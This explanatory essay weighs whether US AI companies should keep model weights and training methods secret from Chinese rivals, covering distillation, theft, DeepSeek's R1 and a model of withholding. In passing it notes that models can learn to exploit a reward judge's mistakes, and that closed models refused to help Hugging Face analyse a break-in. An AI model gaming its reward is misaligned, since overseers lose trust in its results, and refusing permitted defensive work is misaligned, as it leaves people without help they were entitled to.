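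In May 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, published by CSET, Toner called protecting the leading companies' trade secrets a critical national security interest. She gave equal weight to the government's need to monitor what those companies are building.

Free copying may also discourage investment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in May 2017, a month before Google published the Transformer paper. A company that cannot keep the profits from its ideas has less reason to pay for research. But openness also saves companies from repeating one another's work, and some companies would still do open research to attract staff and keep up with the field. Bostrom concluded that a general rule favouring openness could speed up AI progress or slow it down.

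Because nobody can recall published weights, supporters of keeping them closed think waiting too long is a safer mistake than publishing too soon. A company that waits six months and finds no danger has lost only six months of wider use, whereas one that publishes at once may permanently give the Chinese military something useful. But users may settle on a Chinese model while the company waits.

Whether keeping methods secret protects the American lead depends on which side has the better methods. Suppose American companies have five times as much compute as Chinese ones, and secret methods that make each chip three times as productive. Their lead is then a factor of 15, and publishing the methods would reduce it to 5. But if the Chinese companies had the secret methods instead, the American lead would be only about 1.7, and it would rise to 5 if everyone published. Toner told the House subcommittee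 that access to compute was the biggest American advantage, and Bostrom expected compute and data to decide the race if everyone had the same algorithms.

American companies might do best by keeping their own methods secret while reading what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish. This is roughly what they have done since 2023, though it will last only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing.

### What Anthropic wants

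Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout from the July letter defending open weights. But in the statement Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not ask for closed weights, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not Chinese companies publish their weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that this is a claim about which state should have powerful AI rather than a safety argument. The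 objection is fair, but the claim is still relevant to national advantage.

Amodei asks for three other measures. He wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, to act against industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The statement is mostly about Chinese models and does not discuss whether American companies should publish their best weights. But Amodei's view of distillation suggests an argument against publishing them. If Chinese companies gain a lot from an American model's answers, they would gain more from its weights, because they could generate as many answers as they liked without anyone noticing or cutting them off. It is therefore consistent to oppose a ban on Chinese open models and to want American companies to keep their most capable weights closed.

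### Time for safety work

Bostrom was more concerned with safety than with which country leads. He expected openness to bring competitors closer together, which would make it harder for the leader to slow down. If a developer needs six months of safety work after the rest of an advanced system is ready, an eight-month lead lets it do the work and still release first. With a two-month lead, it has to skip the work or let a less careful competitor overtake it. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes the system slower or less capable.

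The best American models are roughly three to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so even a few extra months could matter. But the United States cannot use its lead to slow down and work on safety while its companies compete with one another. Google had the best model in late 2025 and was behind several American rivals by August 2026. If Google had paused for six months, keeping its methods from China would not have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from overtaking it. American companies would have to slow down together and spend the time on safety.

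Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. Outside researchers may notice risks that a developer's own staff overlook, since people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. He added that openness may do little harm in the early years, because the information would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. A developer could therefore start open and become closed later. But if it can do so whenever it likes, its openness does not credibly commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI.

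The Transformer fits this reasoning quite well. Google published it years before anyone built a model that worried governments, and even if it hadn't, every serious developer would probably have had something similar by then.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The best-known test of how long a secret method lasts began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave the general idea of using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, but left out the algorithm, the training data and how OpenAI rewarded good reasoning.

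OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning. Developers who used the model in their own software paid for the reasoning tokens but could not see them. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's explanation, which cites "competitive advantage" as well as user experience and the option to monitor the model's reasoning. A rival with access to the full reasoning could have trained its own model to imitate it.

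DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 announcement. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported a score of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for the December version of o1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the kind of detail that OpenAI withheld. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using GRPO, its algorithm for comparing several answers to the same question. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format. It checked mathematics against known results and tested code by running it. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated about 5.3 million answers. The paper's current version gives R1-Zero's AIME score as 77.9%, while DeepSeek first reported 71.0%.

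DeepSeek also warns in the paper about methods that can fail. It did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during large-scale training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, also describes:

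1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It selected good answers from the resulting model, added material on other subjects, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples in total.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding answers that were helpful and harmless.

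DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data or the full training code. Another laboratory could follow the method but would have to collect its own questions and write much of the software.

DeepSeek certainly learned from the o1 announcement that the approach worked, and how well. Whether it also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models is more disputed. The House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), the record of the hearing where Toner testified, includes two accusations that it did. Representative Darrell Issa said that DeepSeek's system contained models "clearly" taken from OpenAI. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the harvesting of American models' outputs "intellectual looting". Neither remark identifies which part of R1 came from OpenAI. DeepSeek wrote that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs,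 but that some of the web pages it used contained answers from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's method for training R1 looks largely independent of OpenAI's work. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, and had already used it to train a mathematics model. R1-Zero learned to reason from automatic checks of its answers, without examples of reasoning from people or other models. Outputs from OpenAI's models could still have improved V3 or the examples used in the first stage of R1's training.

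One case can show that secrecy sometimes fails quickly, but not how long it usually lasts. People remember R1 because it came so soon, and nobody can list the methods that are still secret. The 130 days also understate OpenAI's head start, since OpenAI had the method before it announced o1. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger successor. If OpenAI had published its method in September, DeepSeek might have finished sooner.

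DeepSeek also ended the secrecy for everyone else by publishing what it had found in R1. A secret therefore lasts only until the first rival discovers and publishes it. Suppose five rivals work independently, each with a constant chance of discovering a method over time, and each would need two years on average. The first of them would succeed after about five months on average.

A better estimate would require knowing, for many methods, when a company first used each one and when a rival first matched it. Companies have little reason to release those dates.

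### Staff moves and theft

Methods also spread when employees change jobs. Toner points out that a valuable secret about training may be only a sentence or two long, and that researchers often take such knowledge to a new employer. At the House hearing, Representative Thomas Massie asked whether the biggest risk was that somebody would hire the employees. John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, replied that he hoped employees would respect their duty of confidentiality, but agreed that such hiring was one of the risks.

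The country does not lose its lead when researchers move between American companies, as they did in most of the moves by the Transformer team. Secrecy may therefore be better at keeping methods inside the country than inside one company.

Stricter checks on staff could harm the lead they are meant to protect. Representative Hank Johnson cited a study that found immigrants founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 top American AI companies. About 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields were international. Toner recommends closer vetting of people with access to the most sensitive secrets, but warns against broad measures aimed at immigrants.

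Thieves have already taken secrets from AI companies and their suppliers. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about how the company developed its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many about Google's AI chips. This was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

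None of these thefts is known to have included a frontier model's weights. But a company that protects its secrets poorly may give up the benefits of openness without keeping those secrets from its rivals.

### Distillation

Even if a company keeps its weights secret, a rival can capture some of their value through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the company's model. Google researchers introduced the modern form of the technique in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, such as Google's Gemini Flash models.

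In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Anthropic, whose report was the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

That is 20 times as many interactions as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its six small reasoning models, though some were probably useless for training. But at 1,000 tokens each, they would be only 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Distillation on this scale could help considerably in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can matter, but it could not replace pre-training.

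Experts disagree about how much training on a rival's answers has helped Chinese companies. Amodei thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Toner thinks it helps at least somewhat but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and that their own innovation matters at least as much. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of the same model with equal compute, only one of them on a rival's answers, and comparing the results.

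It is also unclear when distillation is illegal. The three American companies consider it a breach of their terms of service for a customer to use their models to train a competitor. But a breach of contract is not necessarily theft of trade secrets. The main federal law on trade secrets, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, requires "improper means", such as theft or misrepresentation, and does not count reverse engineering as improper.

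A Chinese company could therefore argue that it paid for the answers and studied a product that was on sale. The American company might reply that the Chinese company hid its identity behind thousands of accounts, or used the answers to recreate secret training data. Toner thinks the second claim could succeed. The American company would also have to describe the secret to the court. Villasenor expects this to be difficult when the company's own engineers do not understand what a system has learned.

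Witnesses at the House hearing disagreed about the remedy. Jensen wanted Congress to update the law to deal with distillation. Christopher Mohr, who heads a software industry association, thought American companies already had the legal rights they needed and that the problem was getting China to respect them.

Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, questions whether AI companies should complain about distillation, since they have faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. The lawsuits weaken the companies' moral case but don't change distillation's effect on the American lead.

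A company can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious accounts. Toner warns that these measures also block legitimate customers. A company that stopped selling access would prevent distillation, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its next model.

### A model of who gets delayed

Withholding an AI model delays only those who cannot get something equally good elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model around this idea. It compares the total benefits and harms to society and does not measure any country's lead, but the adversaries it covers include a rival government.

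The model starts with a laboratory that has finished training an AI system with both peaceful and harmful uses. Three groups might use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as governments and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign substitute.
- Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders include the many organisations and software developers who protect computer systems.

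Commey assumes that if the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. In the main example, adversaries do so at a rate of 0.95 per year (λ_S) and defenders at 0.70 (λ_D). The average wait is one divided by the rate, or 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders. After one year, adversaries have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, and defenders 50%. Immediate release would raise both groups' chance of access to 100%, which helps the defenders more.

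Whether withholding pays also depends on how much harm the delay prevents. In the simplest version of the model, Commey's condition can be rearranged as:

H × ρ / (λ_S + ρ) > G

H is the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. G is the net gain from everyone else's access, minus the harm from opportunistic misuse and from being unable to recall the weights. The discount rate, ρ, sets how much less future harm counts than present harm.

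Commey sets ρ at 0.35. In the main example, withholding prevents 0.35 / (0.95 + 0.35), or about 27%, of the adversaries' harm, so it is worthwhile only if G is less than 27% of H. If adversaries needed 130 days on average, the time between o1 and R1, withholding would prevent about 11%. If they needed ten years, it would prevent 78%.

The full model assumes that a large gap between attackers and defenders is disproportionately harmful. It compares four policies by their welfare scores (higher is better), first with the main example's inputs and then with 2,048 other combinations of inputs.

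| Policy | Welfare in the main example | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access, with no release of weights | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In Commey's main example, the best policy gives selected defenders the AI model 1.72 years before the public. Commey assumes they need about five months on average to put it to use, which gives them a 72% chance of doing so before the adversaries find a substitute. But that delay is close to the longest Commey's analysis allows, so Commey does not treat it as a recommendation.

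All of these inputs, including the rates, benefits and harms, are guesses, and Commey calls them illustrative. The percentages in the table are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the input ranges, but in only 7.7% with narrower ranges.

The discount rate needs particular caution because Commey never varies it. At a rate of 0.35, harm a year from now counts for only about 70% as much as harm today, which makes delay look valuable. At 0.05, withholding would prevent 5% of the adversaries' harm in the simple version instead of 27%.

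The model, which begins after the laboratory has finished training, also leaves out how a rival might use the published weights to build its next AI system. This effect matters most for the American lead, and including it would strengthen the case for withholding frontier weights.

But if the rival already has an equally good model, withholding does little to limit what the rival can do. Anthropic used similar reasoning to object to the government's June 2026 restrictions on its models, and The Next Web points out that the July letter makes the same case for open weights.

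### Whether defenders need published weights

Misuse affects national advantage because attacks on American companies and infrastructure weaken the country. The signatories of the July letter believe broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) quotes their warning that closed models can also be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

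Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions before each release.

Computer security provides better evidence for the letter's argument. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model on its own machines to analyse the July break-in after closed models refused to help. But it only needed a model it could run privately, and that doesn't require publishing the weights. Commey suggests giving important organisations a vetted model to run themselves, without necessarily publishing it. This could protect American defenders without giving China the weights, though every extra copy could be stolen.

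### Where methods and weights need different answers

Weights are easier to keep secret than methods. An employee can remember a method but would have to copy the weights, which Toner estimates take up several terabytes for a leading model. Copying four terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about nine hours, which gives a company with good security a chance to notice. A rival can also rediscover a method through its own experiments, as DeepSeek seems largely to have done. A rival that cannot steal weights has to train its own model, which takes chips that Chinese companies lack.

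Secrecy can protect weights for much of a model's useful life, but it may protect a method for only a few months. The case for closure is strongest for the weights of the most capable American models, and it weakens once a Chinese open model has caught up. If that takes six months, an American company that then publishes its weights gives users an American alternative and gives Chinese developers little new capability, though they might still learn something from the design.

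American companies can more safely publish methods whose benefits grow with compute, as the Transformer's probably do, while they have more chips than Chinese companies. They have a better reason to keep a method secret if it saves the same share of compute at every scale, because it may be worth more to a Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips.

Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" if it did not reveal too much else. Toner found little overlap between the secrets rivals want and the information the public and government need, such as test results and companies' reasons for believing their safeguards are sufficient. A company can publish this information while keeping its weights and training methods closed.
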